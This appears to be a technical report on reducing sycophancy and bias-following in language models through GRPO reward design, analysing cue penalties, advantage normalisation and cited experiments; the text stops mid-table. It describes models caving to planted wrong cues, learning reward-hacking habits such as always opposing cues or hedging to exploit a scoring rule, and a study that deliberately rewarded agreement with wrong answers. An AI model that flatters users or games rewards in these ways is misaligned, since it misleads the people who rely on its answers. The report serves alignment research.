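# Penalising bias-following in reinforcement learning for language models without rewarding agreement with the bias

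## Prompt cues, bias-following and how a reward trains a model

A language model's answer to a question can depend on words in the prompt that have nothing to do with the question. Researchers call this sycophancy when the words express a user's opinion, bandwagon bias when they claim that most people favour an answer, and authority bias when they cite an expert. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores on its own responses, can weaken this dependence. Scoring the responses is difficult because a model can produce the same response by working out the right answer or by merely accepting a hint.

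### One question, three prompts

An example is the question of whether the Great Wall of China is visible from space with the naked eye. Option A is "yes" and option B, the correct answer, is "no".

| Prompt | Sentence added after the options | Answer it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | none |
| Supportive | "90% of people believe option B is better" | B, correct |
| Adversarial | "90% of people believe option A is better" | A, wrong |

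The added sentence is a cue, meaning text that points to one answer without bearing on whether that answer is true. The wording comes from *Making Bias Non-Predictive* by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who sampled the percentages from between 50 and 100 instead of taking them from a poll. They also show that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 answers this question correctly without a cue but reverses its answer when the prompt includes a cue claiming a consensus for visibility.

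A model agrees with a cue whenever it gives the cued answer, but it follows the bias only if it gives that answer because the cue points to it. A single response cannot show why the model gave it. A model that answers B to the supportive prompt may simply know the answer, and one that answers A to the adversarial prompt may have absorbed the popular myth, in which case it would answer A to all three versions. Detecting bias-following therefore requires comparing the response with the model's answer to the clean prompt.

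### Measuring the effect of a cue

Accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, should be measured separately on clean, supportive and adversarial prompts. A model that follows cues gains accuracy on supportive prompts and loses it on adversarial ones, so its average over the two can look normal.

The robustness rate, which Wang and colleagues report beside accuracy, is the share of questions on which the answer stays the same after the cue goes in:

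$$\text{robustness rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{\text{clean}} = \hat{y}_i^{\text{cued}}\right]$$

The adversarial robustness rate ignores the direction in which an answer changes. Before any bias training, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B scored 77.0% on the clean test prompts and 70.1% on the adversarial ones, a loss of about seven points, but its adversarial robustness rate was only 63.6%. Each question had two options, so if clean accuracy was the same on the questions that received adversarial cues, these figures imply that about 22% of answers moved from the right option to the cued wrong one and about 15% moved from wrong to right.

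A directional measure avoids that merging. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, take one response to each version of a question. They set *b* to 1 if the response to the cued prompt gives the cued answer, and *u* to 1 if the response to the clean prompt gives that same answer. The towards-bias switch rate is then

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max\bigl(0,\; b(x) - u(x)\bigr)$$

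which counts only the questions where adding the cue moved the answer to the cued option. Exchanging *b* and *u* gives the away-from-bias rate. The two deserve separate reporting. As the benchmark critique *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out, a pooled rate of following can shift merely because the question set contains more items that the model gets wrong at baseline.

Neither the robustness rate nor the switch rate isolates the cue's effect, because models usually sample their answers. If a model gives B on the Great Wall question with probability 0.8 and the cue has no influence on it, two independent samples match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. On a set of such questions, the robustness rate would be 68% and the towards-bias switch rate on adversarial prompts would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, even with no bias-following. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that their switch rates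 mix changes caused by the cue with changes caused by sampling.

Two methods partly correct for this noise. The first subtracts the away-from-bias rate from the towards-bias rate, which cancels the noise on average because an inert cue produces both kinds of switch equally often. However, it also cancels real effects when a model follows the cue on some questions and avoids it on others. The second runs the model again without the cue to estimate the background rate directly. Huang and Zhang (2026) used this method in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* to study a related problem, in which a user disputes an answer the model has already given. They replayed each conversation without the user's objection and counted only the excess of changed answers over that control. For one of their eleven models, Claude Haiku 4.5, the background rate reached 26% on part of an arithmetic test.

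*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) put the harmless phrase "Please answer this question:" in front of its prompts and found that 1% to 4% of answers switched, which it attributes to prompt sensitivity. A professor's supposed opinion changed 18.7% of DeepSeek R1's answers, well above that range, so that effect is real. A planted earlier answer changed 2.2% of a Gemini reasoning model's answers, which may be due to prompt sensitivity alone.

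### From a reward to a changed model

In reinforcement learning the model is a policy, a probability distribution π(*y* | *x*) over responses *y* to a prompt *x*. A reward function assigns each response a number, and training raises the probability of responses that score well.

A correct-answer reward is 1 if the final answer matches an answer key and 0 otherwise. The reward can also come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that a rater prefers response *y* to *y′* is σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)), where σ is the logistic function and *r* is the learned score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) distinguish the two kinds of reward in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. An answer-key reward that favours agreement with a false belief is badly specified, but a learned reward that does so may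 be faithfully reproducing the raters' preferences.

Most designs in this report train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with the DeepSeekMath model. GRPO compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. The following example shows one step on the adversarial Great Wall prompt, with a group of four responses and a reward for correct answers.

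1. The policy produces four responses, each with its reasoning. Their final answers are B, A, A and A.
2. The answer key assigns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0.
3. The group's average is 0.25. Subtracting it gives each response its advantage: +0.75 for the response ending in B and −0.25 for each of the others.
4. The update multiplies each advantage by the gradient of that response's log-probability and averages over the group. The B response becomes more probable and the A responses less so.

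In symbols, for a group of *G* responses with rewards *R*ᵢ and average R̄, the reward part of the update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(R_i-\bar R\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues use this version with groups of eight. Many others also divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which changes how heavily a given penalty weighs from one group to the next.

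If the same step is run on the supportive prompt with answers B, B, B and A, the average reward is 0.75 and each correct response receives +0.25. One correct response may have reasoned about the width of the wall and the resolution of the human eye, while another wrote that 90% of people can't be wrong. The update reinforces both equally. A correct-answer reward can therefore strengthen bias-following on any prompt where following the bias leads to the correct answer, and nothing in that group of four responses would reveal it.

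When all four responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt's reward contributes nothing to learning, whether the responses are all right or all wrong. A small bonus for correct formatting can make a uniformly wrong group affect training again. If three wrong responses earn a bonus of 0.1 and the fourth earns none, the average is 0.075, and the three well-formatted wrong responses each receive a positive advantage of 0.025. *EFRame* (2025) warns that once accuracy no longer varies within a group, secondary terms such as length or format decide the update. *CoRPO* (2025) traces a related fault to the group average, which can reward a wrong response for beating worse ones, and sets a minimum standard of correctness so that wrong responses never get a positive advantage. Any extra reward term for cues enters this same calculation.

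The objective usually also subtracts a penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π is the policy being trained and π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the starting policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. Suppose the starting policy gives the cued wrong answer half the time and training cuts that to 10%. Counting the final answer alone, the divergence is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. With the β of 0.0005 that Wang and colleagues chose, the penalty is less than 0.0002, which is trivial compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. With the 0.05 that Imran and colleagues used, it is about 0.018. The divergence over whole responses, including the reasoning, can be much larger, so the penalty mainly discourages wholesale changes in how the model writes.

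### Where cue-following comes from

The older explanation is that models learn to agree from preference data. Sharma and colleagues argued in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people comparing responses sometimes prefer the one that agrees with them. A reward model trained on those choices scores agreement more highly, and a policy trained against that reward model agrees more often. Shapira and colleagues have since worked out the conditions under which preference optimisation amplifies agreement.

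Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested whether this stage of training creates the habit. They took multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, LogiQA and TruthfulQA) and added cues pointing to a wrong option. The four main types of cue were a user's suggested answer, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an example showing the same question with a wrong label. The models came from six families and training recipes and had 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers tested each one alongside its base model, the version that has only been pretrained on text.

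Their main measure, the caving rate, is how often the model switches to the cued wrong option on questions it answers correctly without the cue. Because it excludes questions the model gets wrong anyway, this rate is higher than a towards-bias switch rate over the whole set. They read answers directly from the scores the model assigns to the option letters, which removes the sampling noise described above but not sensitivity to extra words in general.

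Base models readily followed cues when given the question as plain text. The table gives caving rates for base models and their instruction-tuned versions on questions that both answered correctly without the cue.

| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, tuned | Chat format, base | Chat format, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 69.9% | 62.4% | 0.0% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
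| Llama-3.1 8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 24.8% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |

In the chat columns, tuning seems to increase caving in four of the six models, which could explain the older impression. But four of the base models got only 11% to 16% of uncued questions right in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, tuning significantly reduced caving in four models. Caving rose only in OLMo-2, and that rise was no longer statistically significant when the researchers scored generated text.

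They then tested how much fine-tuning it takes for bias-following to appear in chat. They fine-tuned the Llama-3.1 8B base model for 50 optimisation steps on about 200 generic assistant examples, none containing a cue. The model chose the cued wrong answer on 86% to 94% of 400 cued prompts, depending on which examples they drew. The comparison model, fine-tuned on the full Tulu-3 mixture of 939,000 examples, did so on 80%. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of code gave 81% to 91%.

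Those percentages overstate how often a cue would change the answer to an ordinary question, because the 400 prompts were ones on which Llama's own instruct model had already followed the cue, and the lightly tuned models answered fewer of the uncued versions correctly. The comparison is more reliable on a set of prompts chosen without regard to any model's answers, where the cue raised the probability of the wrong option by 47 percentage points after light tuning, the same as in the fully tuned model. Learning to answer in a chat format seems to be enough to bring out a tendency already acquired in pretraining.

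Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. Attention heads carry information between positions in a text. In three of five models, resetting eight heads to their values without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the flips, pooled over the four cue types, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. Copying the base model's query and output weights for such heads into a tuned model left caving almost unchanged, at 81% to 82% compared with 80%. So those weights do not account for the difference between base and tuned models, although tuning could have changed other parts of the network. The finding is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because on free-form questions the same heads accounted for only 15.6% of flips in Gemma-2 2B and 7.1% in Llama-3.1 8B, the latter barely above chance.

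Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 from before and after the final training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an answer key or similar check determines the reward. The cue's effect on the probability of the wrong option grew in 12 of 13 comparisons, 11 of them significant after correction for multiple tests. The increases were modest, about 7.5 percentage points for both Tulu-3 8B and OLMo-2 7B on suggested answers of varying strength. The exception, Tulu-3 70B, had received a far smaller weight update. These results show that rewarding correctness does not always reduce bias-following, though two pipelines are too few to show that every answer-key reward increases it.

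Swapping attention patterns in six middle layers between the checkpoints before and after that stage moved each checkpoint's cue effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. Directly reducing attention to the cue also weakened its influence, whether the cue was right or wrong. In Gemma-2 2B, this removed 75% of the caving that wrong cues added and 76% of the accuracy that correct cues added.

The two accounts of where bias-following comes from are compatible. The tendency exists before preference training, which can then make a model more agreeable, especially on matters of opinion, which these multiple-choice tests do not cover. The effect of GRPO depends on how strong the tendency is when training begins. If a policy gives the cued wrong answer in 90% of its samples, every response in a group of four will give that answer about 66% of the time, and every response in a group of eight about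 43% of the time. Those groups contain no better response to reinforce, and a penalty applied equally to every response cancels out when the advantage is computed.

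## Which habit each reward makes optimal

Whether an extra reward term improves a model depends on which habit then earns the most reward. For a question with two options, a few lines of algebra show which habit that is. The threshold below and the figures based on it are this report's own calculations, not results from the cited papers.

### Four outcomes and one threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The designer can then add four terms to this reward. When the cue is right, the model gets an agreement bonus *b* for giving the cued answer or a dissent penalty *d* for rejecting it. When the cue is wrong, it gets a following penalty *f* for giving the cued answer or a resistance bonus *g* for rejecting it.

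| Prompt | Model gives the cued answer | Model rejects it | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive (cue right) | 1 + *b* | −*d* | *S* = 1 + *b* + *d* |
| Adversarial (cue wrong) | −*f* | 1 + *g* | *A* = 1 + *f* + *g* |

The letters *S* and *A* stand for the two gaps and have nothing to do with the labels of the options.

The model sees the cue without knowing whether it is right. Let *q* be the probability, given everything in the prompt, that the cued option is correct. Giving the cued answer earns *q*(1 + *b*) − (1 − *q*)*f* on average, and rejecting it earns (1 − *q*)(1 + *g*) − *qd*. The difference between them is *qS* − (1 − *q*)*A*, so the policy with the highest expected reward gives the cued answer only when

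$$q > \frac{A}{A+S}$$

With balanced cues the cue is no evidence, and *q* is simply how likely the cued option looks from the question alone.

| Reward | *A* | *S* | Threshold | Best habit when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-answer reward | 1 | 1 | 50% | Give the likelier answer |
| With an agreement bonus of 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 40% | Follow the cue |
| With a following penalty of 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 60% | Oppose the cue |
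| With both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | Give the likelier answer |

If the reward subtracts 0.5 for following the cue to a wrong answer, a model that puts 55% on "no" for the Great Wall question does best by contradicting the cue. When the cue favours "no", that answer earns 0.55 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.325 on average, while "yes" earns 0.45, so the best policy answers "yes" even though the model gives it a lower probability. When the cue favours "yes", the best policy answers "no". With balanced cues, always contradicting the cue on questions like this one makes the model right half the time, compared with 55% if it ignored the cue. The agreement bonus reduces accuracy by the same amount because it makes the model accept whichever answer the cue favours.

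Neither reward changes the model's answer to a question on which it is more than 60% sure. One gap would have to be more than nine times the other to overturn an answer the model holds with 90% confidence. The harm is therefore limited to questions the model is unsure about, and its size depends on how often these come up in training and in use.

Wang and colleagues argue that on balanced cues, no policy that uses the cue can earn more reward than one that relies on its own reasoning. This is true when the gaps are equal, but their weights give *A* = 2 and *S* = 1.3. The threshold is then about 61%, so a model that is 55% sure of an answer earns more reward by opposing the cue.

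As the last row of the table shows, a following penalty is neutral if the supportive gap grows by the same amount. When the two gaps are equal, the reward is a multiple of the correct-answer reward plus a constant for each prompt, so it has the same best policy. Therefore, in a two-option task with balanced cues, no setting of these four terms gives an optimal policy that behaves better than the one from rewarding correctness alone. Larger equal gaps can still strengthen the push toward correct answers relative to the KL penalty and any format bonus, which may matter in a short run.

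### Changing the share of correct cues

Suppose now that the cue is right in a share *s* of the training prompts, whatever the question. The cue has become evidence, and it multiplies the odds on the cued option by *s*/(1 − *s*). If *p* is the probability of the cued option judged from the question alone, the best policy gives the cued answer when

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s} > \frac{A}{S}$$

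Changing how often the cue is right in the data therefore has the same effect on the best policy as changing the reward weights. A penalty of 0.5 for following the cue, applied to balanced cues, has the same best policy as a correct-answer reward on data where the cue is right 40% of the time. Making the cue right 60% of the time would cancel the penalty exactly.

A model may learn a simple fixed habit instead of weighing the odds this way. The next table compares three such habits for a model that answers 75% of questions correctly when it ignores the cue. Each cell gives the range of *s* in which the habit gets more reward than the other two.

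| Reward | Always oppose | Ignore the cue | Always follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-answer reward | below 25% | 25% to 75% | above 75% |
| With an agreement bonus of 0.5 | below 18% | 18% to 67% | above 67% |
| With a following penalty of 0.5 | below 33% | 33% to 82% | above 82% |

For this model, balanced data falls well within the middle column. The margin is smaller for a weaker model. At 60% accuracy on balanced data, the 0.5 penalty for following makes "always oppose" earn as much as honest work, and below 60% "always oppose" earns more. Hard questions can therefore lead a model to oppose the cues even when the cues are balanced.

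Wang and colleagues tested the extreme case on Qwen3-4B by making every training cue wrong. A model can then earn full reward on every prompt by rejecting the cue, without reading the question. The adversarial robustness rate rose from 63.6% to 84.2%, but the supportive robustness rate fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. The trained model had begun to abandon answers because a cue supported them. It did not oppose every cue, perhaps because a prompt provides no training signal when all eight sampled responses are already right. Cues in real use will also be right more often than chance, so a habit of opposing them would cause more errors there than on balanced tests.

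### A dissent penalty is an agreement bonus

Because GRPO subtracts the group's average, *b* and *d* in the payoff table matter only through their sum. Here is a supportive prompt with three correct responses and one wrong one:

| Extra term | Rewards | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of the wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Agreement bonus of 0.3 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 0 | +0.325 | −0.975 |
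| Dissent penalty of 0.3 | 1, 1, 1, −0.3 | +0.325 | −0.975 |

The last two rows produce identical updates. Wang and colleagues give no bonus for agreeing with a correct cue, reasoning that it could teach the model to follow every cue, but they deduct 0.3 for rejecting a correct cue. In their two-option format, this deduction trains the model exactly as a bonus of 0.3 would. The larger reward gap on adversarial prompts keeps their reward from favouring the cue.

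The equivalence fails if the model can decline to choose. Suppose refusing to pick either option scores 0, and the following penalty and the dissent penalty are both 2. Giving the cued answer then earns 3*q* − 2 on average, and rejecting it earns 1 − 3*q*. Both are negative when *q* is between one third and two thirds, so the best policy on those questions is to refuse. With bonuses of 2 instead of penalties, both answers would have positive expected rewards, so the model would have no reason to refuse. Neither penalty creates this problem alone, because the answer it leaves unpenalised never scores below zero.

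### Dividing by the standard deviation

In the versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation, the size of the gap drops out altogether when only two reward values occur. If a share *p̂* of the responses is correct and correct responses earn Δ more than wrong ones, the standard deviation is Δ√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)). The Δ cancels, leaving

$$\text{advantage}_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}}, \qquad \text{advantage}_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}$$

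*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives these expressions for rewards of 0 and 1, but the same algebra works for any two values. All three rows of the table above would show +0.577 for each correct response and −1.732 for the wrong one. A penalty for following the bias has no effect in such a group, whether it is 0.5 or 50.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. Their method multiplies the reward on each prompt by a factor suited to its difficulty, and the division cancelled that factor. For standard GRPO, they apply the multiplier after the division instead. They note that dropping the division but still subtracting the average would also preserve the factor. Either remedy would work for cue penalties. With the first, a designer who wants gaps of *A* and *S* can multiply the divided advantages by *A* on adversarial prompts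 and by *S* on supportive ones.

Without such a correction, the threshold returns to 50%, whatever the weights. On questions where the model cannot tell a right cue from a wrong one, it gives the cued answer with the same probability, π, on both kinds of prompt. In large groups the standard deviation is then proportional to √(π(1 − π)) on both, and dividing by it gives both kinds equal weight. This removes the effect of a badly chosen bonus, but also that of a carefully chosen penalty, so an implementer could tune the size of a following penalty and see only noise. Wang and colleagues do not divide their advantages by the standard deviation, so their weights do affect the threshold.

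The cancellation is incomplete when a format bonus introduces a third reward value, which happens whenever some responses lack the required format. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards are nearly uniform. In a group of eight where seven responses follow a wrong cue and one resists, the resisting response gets an advantage of 2.65 with division and 0.875 without it. The rare correct answer is therefore strongly reinforced even with no penalty for the others. In that paper's tests, removing the division made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, but it improved both quality and diversity when a learned reward model gave graded scores.

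The division is a problem for graded scores because it treats small and large differences alike. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which end up with similar advantages. A cue penalty added to a reward model's score would be rescaled in the same way, so its effective size would depend on how much the other responses in the group differed.

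### Three or more options

With more than two options, the response to an adversarial prompt can be the correct answer, the cued wrong answer or another wrong answer. A following penalty lowers the reward only for the cued wrong answer, so it is no longer equivalent to a resistance bonus for correct answers.

Suppose four responses contain one correct answer, one cued wrong answer and two other wrong answers. With a correct-answer reward and division by the group's standard deviation, the correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Adding a penalty of 0.5 for following the cue changes these to +1.61 for the correct response, −1.15 for the cued error and −0.23 for each other error. The penalty still has an effect after the division, and most of the negative advantage now falls on the cued answer.

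The same arithmetic causes trouble when no response is correct. If three responses give the cued wrong answer and the fourth gives a different wrong answer, the fourth has an advantage of +1.73, even if the penalty is only 0.001. The update strongly reinforces a wrong answer just because it avoids the cue. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this mechanism in language-model agents that receive a small additional reward for their predictions. When every attempt in a group fails, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the coefficient on the additional reward, so small differences in that reward produce full-sized advantages. Without division, a penalty of 0.5 would give the fourth response an advantage of only +0.375. CoRPO would prevent the reinforcement entirely because it doesn't allow positive advantages for wrong responses.

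Division also upsets the balance between the two penalties. On a supportive prompt with ten options, every wrong answer rejects the cue and incurs the same dissent penalty, so only two reward values occur and the dissent penalty cancels. On adversarial prompts, three reward values occur and the penalty for following the cue remains. If a designer sets the two penalties equal to stay neutral, division means that the model is trained mostly on the penalty for following the cue and will lean towards opposing it.

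Even without division, the cost of a following penalty grows with the number of options. Let *q* be the probability that the cued option is correct and *p′* that of the best alternative. With a following penalty *f* and no other extra term, giving the cued answer is best only when

$$q > \frac{p' + f}{1 + f}$$

Suppose the cued option has a 35% chance of being right, the strongest alternative has 15%, and the other options share the rest. With *f* = 0.5, the cued answer earns 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.025 on average and the alternative earns 0.15. The best policy is therefore to give the alternative, although it is less than half as likely to be right as the cued answer. With two options, the same penalty could make the less likely answer optimal only when the likelier one had less than a 60% chance of being right. A penalty weight that looks mild in a two-option experiment may therefore be severe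 on a ten-option test.

### Why no harmless following penalty exists

Reinforcement learning has an older theory of how to add reward without changing what is optimal. Researchers call the practice shaping, and it can go badly wrong: an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal ended up riding in loops, because each loop collected the additional reward again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to rewards that lack a particular form. The safe form starts from a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state. The agent then receives, for moving from state *s* to state *s′*,

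$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the case without discounting: the gains and losses around any closed loop sum to zero, so riding in circles earns nothing. This form is sufficient to preserve the best policy. It is also necessary, in the sense that any other shaping term will change the best policy in at least some tasks.

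For a language model, the starting state is the prompt *x*, and each token moves the model to a new state. Without discounting, the shaping terms over a whole response add up to Φ(final state) − Φ(*x*), because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. The theory sets the final state's potential to zero, so the total is −Φ(*x*), which depends only on the prompt. Standard GRPO can't target the intermediate steps either, because it gives all tokens in a response the same advantage. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) observe in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this amounts to treating the full response as a single action.

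Subtracting the group average removes any reward term that depends only on the prompt. The only kind of shaping guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged is such a term, so it has no effect on the group comparison. A following penalty must differ between responses to work, so it changes the objective. This change is often invisible, because when the question settles the answer, *q* is 0 or 1 and the correct answer is optimal for any positive *A* and *S*. When the question leaves the answer uncertain, the penalty moves the threshold, so the optimal answer can change.

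### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

In all of these designs, a correct answer still earns more than a wrong one. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) deliberately reversed this to test whether training for agreement damages a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy.

Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 trivia questions, using GRPO for 750 steps with groups of four and a KL coefficient of 0.1. Each prompt stated a wrong answer, taken from another question in the set, and asked whether the model agreed. A response scored +1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting and +0.2 for doing neither, plus up to 0.5 for words such as "certainly" and "definitely". In the payoff table's terms, *A* was −2 and there were no supportive prompts, so the best policy was to agree with every wrong answer.

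Sahoo reports no agreement rate after training, so how far the model's behaviour moved is largely unknown. In a check before training, the model corrected the planted answer on two of three prompts. The loss rose from 0.00007 to 0.016 during training. Advantages within a group average to zero, so most of that loss is probably the KL penalty, which would imply a divergence of about 0.16 from the starting model. The policy changed, but the loss doesn't indicate whether it changed towards agreement.

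The scoring rule gives reason to doubt that it did. The rule detects agreement by looking for the planted answer or an agreeing word in the response, and disagreement by looking for words from a short list that includes "wrong", "actually" and "mistaken". One of the corrections Sahoo quotes says that Keanu Reeves is "an actor, not a painter" and suggests Edgar Degas instead. The quoted part contains no word from the disagreement list, so the rule as published would give it +0.2 for hedging. If the prompt had spelled the actor's name correctly, the correction would have scored +1 for agreement. Hedging was also easier to learn than agreement for a model that usually disagreed. In a group with three contradictions and one hedge, the hedge has a positive advantage, while agreement can't be reinforced until the model samples it.

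Sahoo then tested calibration on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, with no cues in the prompts. He measured it by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence. A second comparison model had received ordinary supervised fine-tuning on correct answers to the same trivia questions.

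| Model | Expected calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.097 | 55.6% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 0.099 | 53.9% |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 0.103 | 54.9% |

The increase of 0.006 over the original model could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), and the 95% interval around each estimate is about 0.05 wide. Sahoo acknowledges this and uses "collapse" for the regime that the trend is supposed to lead to. But even the trend is doubtful, because after a standard correction fitted on 200 of the questions, the agreement-trained model had an error of 0.042 on the other 800, lower than the original model's 0.060.

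A larger run would also need a different control. Sahoo's control used supervised fine-tuning, so even a significant difference could have come from GRPO and not from rewarding agreement. A second GRPO run on the same prompts, with a reward for correct answers, would separate the two effects. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to state the probability of yes-or-no outcomes and found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation greatly worsened calibration on its own. On a gene-perturbation task with Qwen3-4B, the calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Their task rewards stated probabilities directly, so the figures do not transfer to Sahoo's multiple-choice test, but the difference between them is many times larger than the effect he was looking for.

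## Penalising the cued wrong answer on balanced prompts

Sahoo rewarded a model for accepting wrong answers. Wang and colleagues instead use Epistemic Independence Training (EIT), which deducts reward when the model gives a wrong answer that a cue suggested. When the cue is correct, a model that accepts it receives only the ordinary reward for a correct answer.

Wang and colleagues argue that cues attract models because what most people or most experts say is often true, so a model that learns from human text and feedback benefits from relying on it. Neither telling the model to ignore popular opinion nor fine-tuning it on independent-sounding answers removes that incentive. Their method removes it by balancing the training data, so that cues point to the correct answer in half the prompts and to a wrong one in the other half. Following every cue then gives 50% accuracy, the same as guessing,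 and a model can do better only by working on the question. They argue that since agreeing with a correct cue brings no bonus, the best policy must ignore the cue entirely.

### The reward and the experiment

The total reward is the sum of a format term, a correctness term and a cue term. The format term adds 0.1 if the response puts its reasoning inside the expected tags and ends with an answer that a program can extract, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. For a response in the right format, the terms add up as follows.

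| Prompt | Final answer | Format | Correctness | Cue term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Correct | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.5 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial | Cued wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Adversarial | Another wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Supportive | Correct | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Supportive | Wrong | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Wang and colleagues use larger weights on adversarial prompts because they consider resisting a wrong cue more important than not contradicting a right one. The reward gives the model no reason to withhold an answer. On adversarial prompts, giving no answer avoids the 0.5 deduction, but so does rejecting the cue, which can also earn the reward for being correct.

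The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic subjects that normally offers ten options, but the experiment used a version with one correct and one incorrect option. Wang and colleagues trained on 4,637 questions in mathematics, physics, law and chemistry, kept 246 from the same subjects for validation, and tested on 432 in biology, computer science, economics and health. Every training prompt contained a majority cue from a set of 24 templates. They ran GRPO for 200 steps and kept the checkpoint at which the reward levelled off, which was step 110 for Qwen3-4B and step 70 for Qwen3-1.7B.

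The tests added three kinds of bias absent from training. Authority cues attach an endorsement by experts or a study to one option. Distraction cues add an irrelevant personal detail, such as a karate hobby. The position test swaps the order of the options. These are the test results for Qwen3-4B.

| Prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Robustness before | Robustness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
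| Clean | 77.0% | 84.4% | | |
| Majority cue, right | 83.8% | 91.9% | 90.4% | 89.7% |
| Majority cue, wrong | 70.1% | 83.3% | 63.6% | 80.0% |
| Authority cue, right | 82.5% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 84.2% |
| Authority cue, wrong | 73.1% | 75.6% | 68.5% | 72.9% |
| Distraction, right option | 78.8% | 77.5% | 62.1% | 72.3% |
| Distraction, wrong option | 45.9% | 85.0% | 40.6% | 79.7% |
| Correct option first | 93.2% | 90.4% | 66.6% | 84.1% |
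| Correct option second | 47.7% | 40.9% | 38.6% | 36.4% |

The majority-cue results are the best evidence for EIT on this model. Accuracy rose by 13.2 points when the cue was wrong and by 8.1 points when it was right, whereas a model that had only learned to oppose cues would have done worse when the cue was right. With a wrong majority cue, the larger but untrained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B scored 72.5% and 75.2%, both well below the trained 4B model.

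Wang and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. Robustness to wrong majority cues was 77.9%, 77.9% and 78.7%, an average of 78.2% (95% interval 77.0% to 79.3%). The 80.0% in the main results is higher than all three and just above that interval. Both the average and the main result are large gains over the untrained model's 63.6%. The gain for authority cues is less certain, because the trained model's interval runs from 69.7% to 77.7% and the untrained model's 68.5% is a single estimate with a margin of error of more than four points.

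### How much of the gain concerns the cue

The gain of 13.2 points on adversarial prompts combines two effects. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points on clean prompts, which contain no cue. The other 5.8 points came from a reduction in the cue's effect, since a wrong majority claim lowered accuracy by 6.9 points before training and by 1.1 points after it.

Another way to isolate dependence on the cue is to subtract accuracy with a wrong cue from accuracy with a right cue. A general improvement in answering questions raises both accuracies, and a model that ignored the cue would have a gap of about zero between them. The table gives this gap in percentage points.

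| Model and questions | Majority, before | Majority, after | Authority, before | Authority, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, validation | 7.7 | 3.9 | 8.6 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, test | 13.1 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 3.7 |
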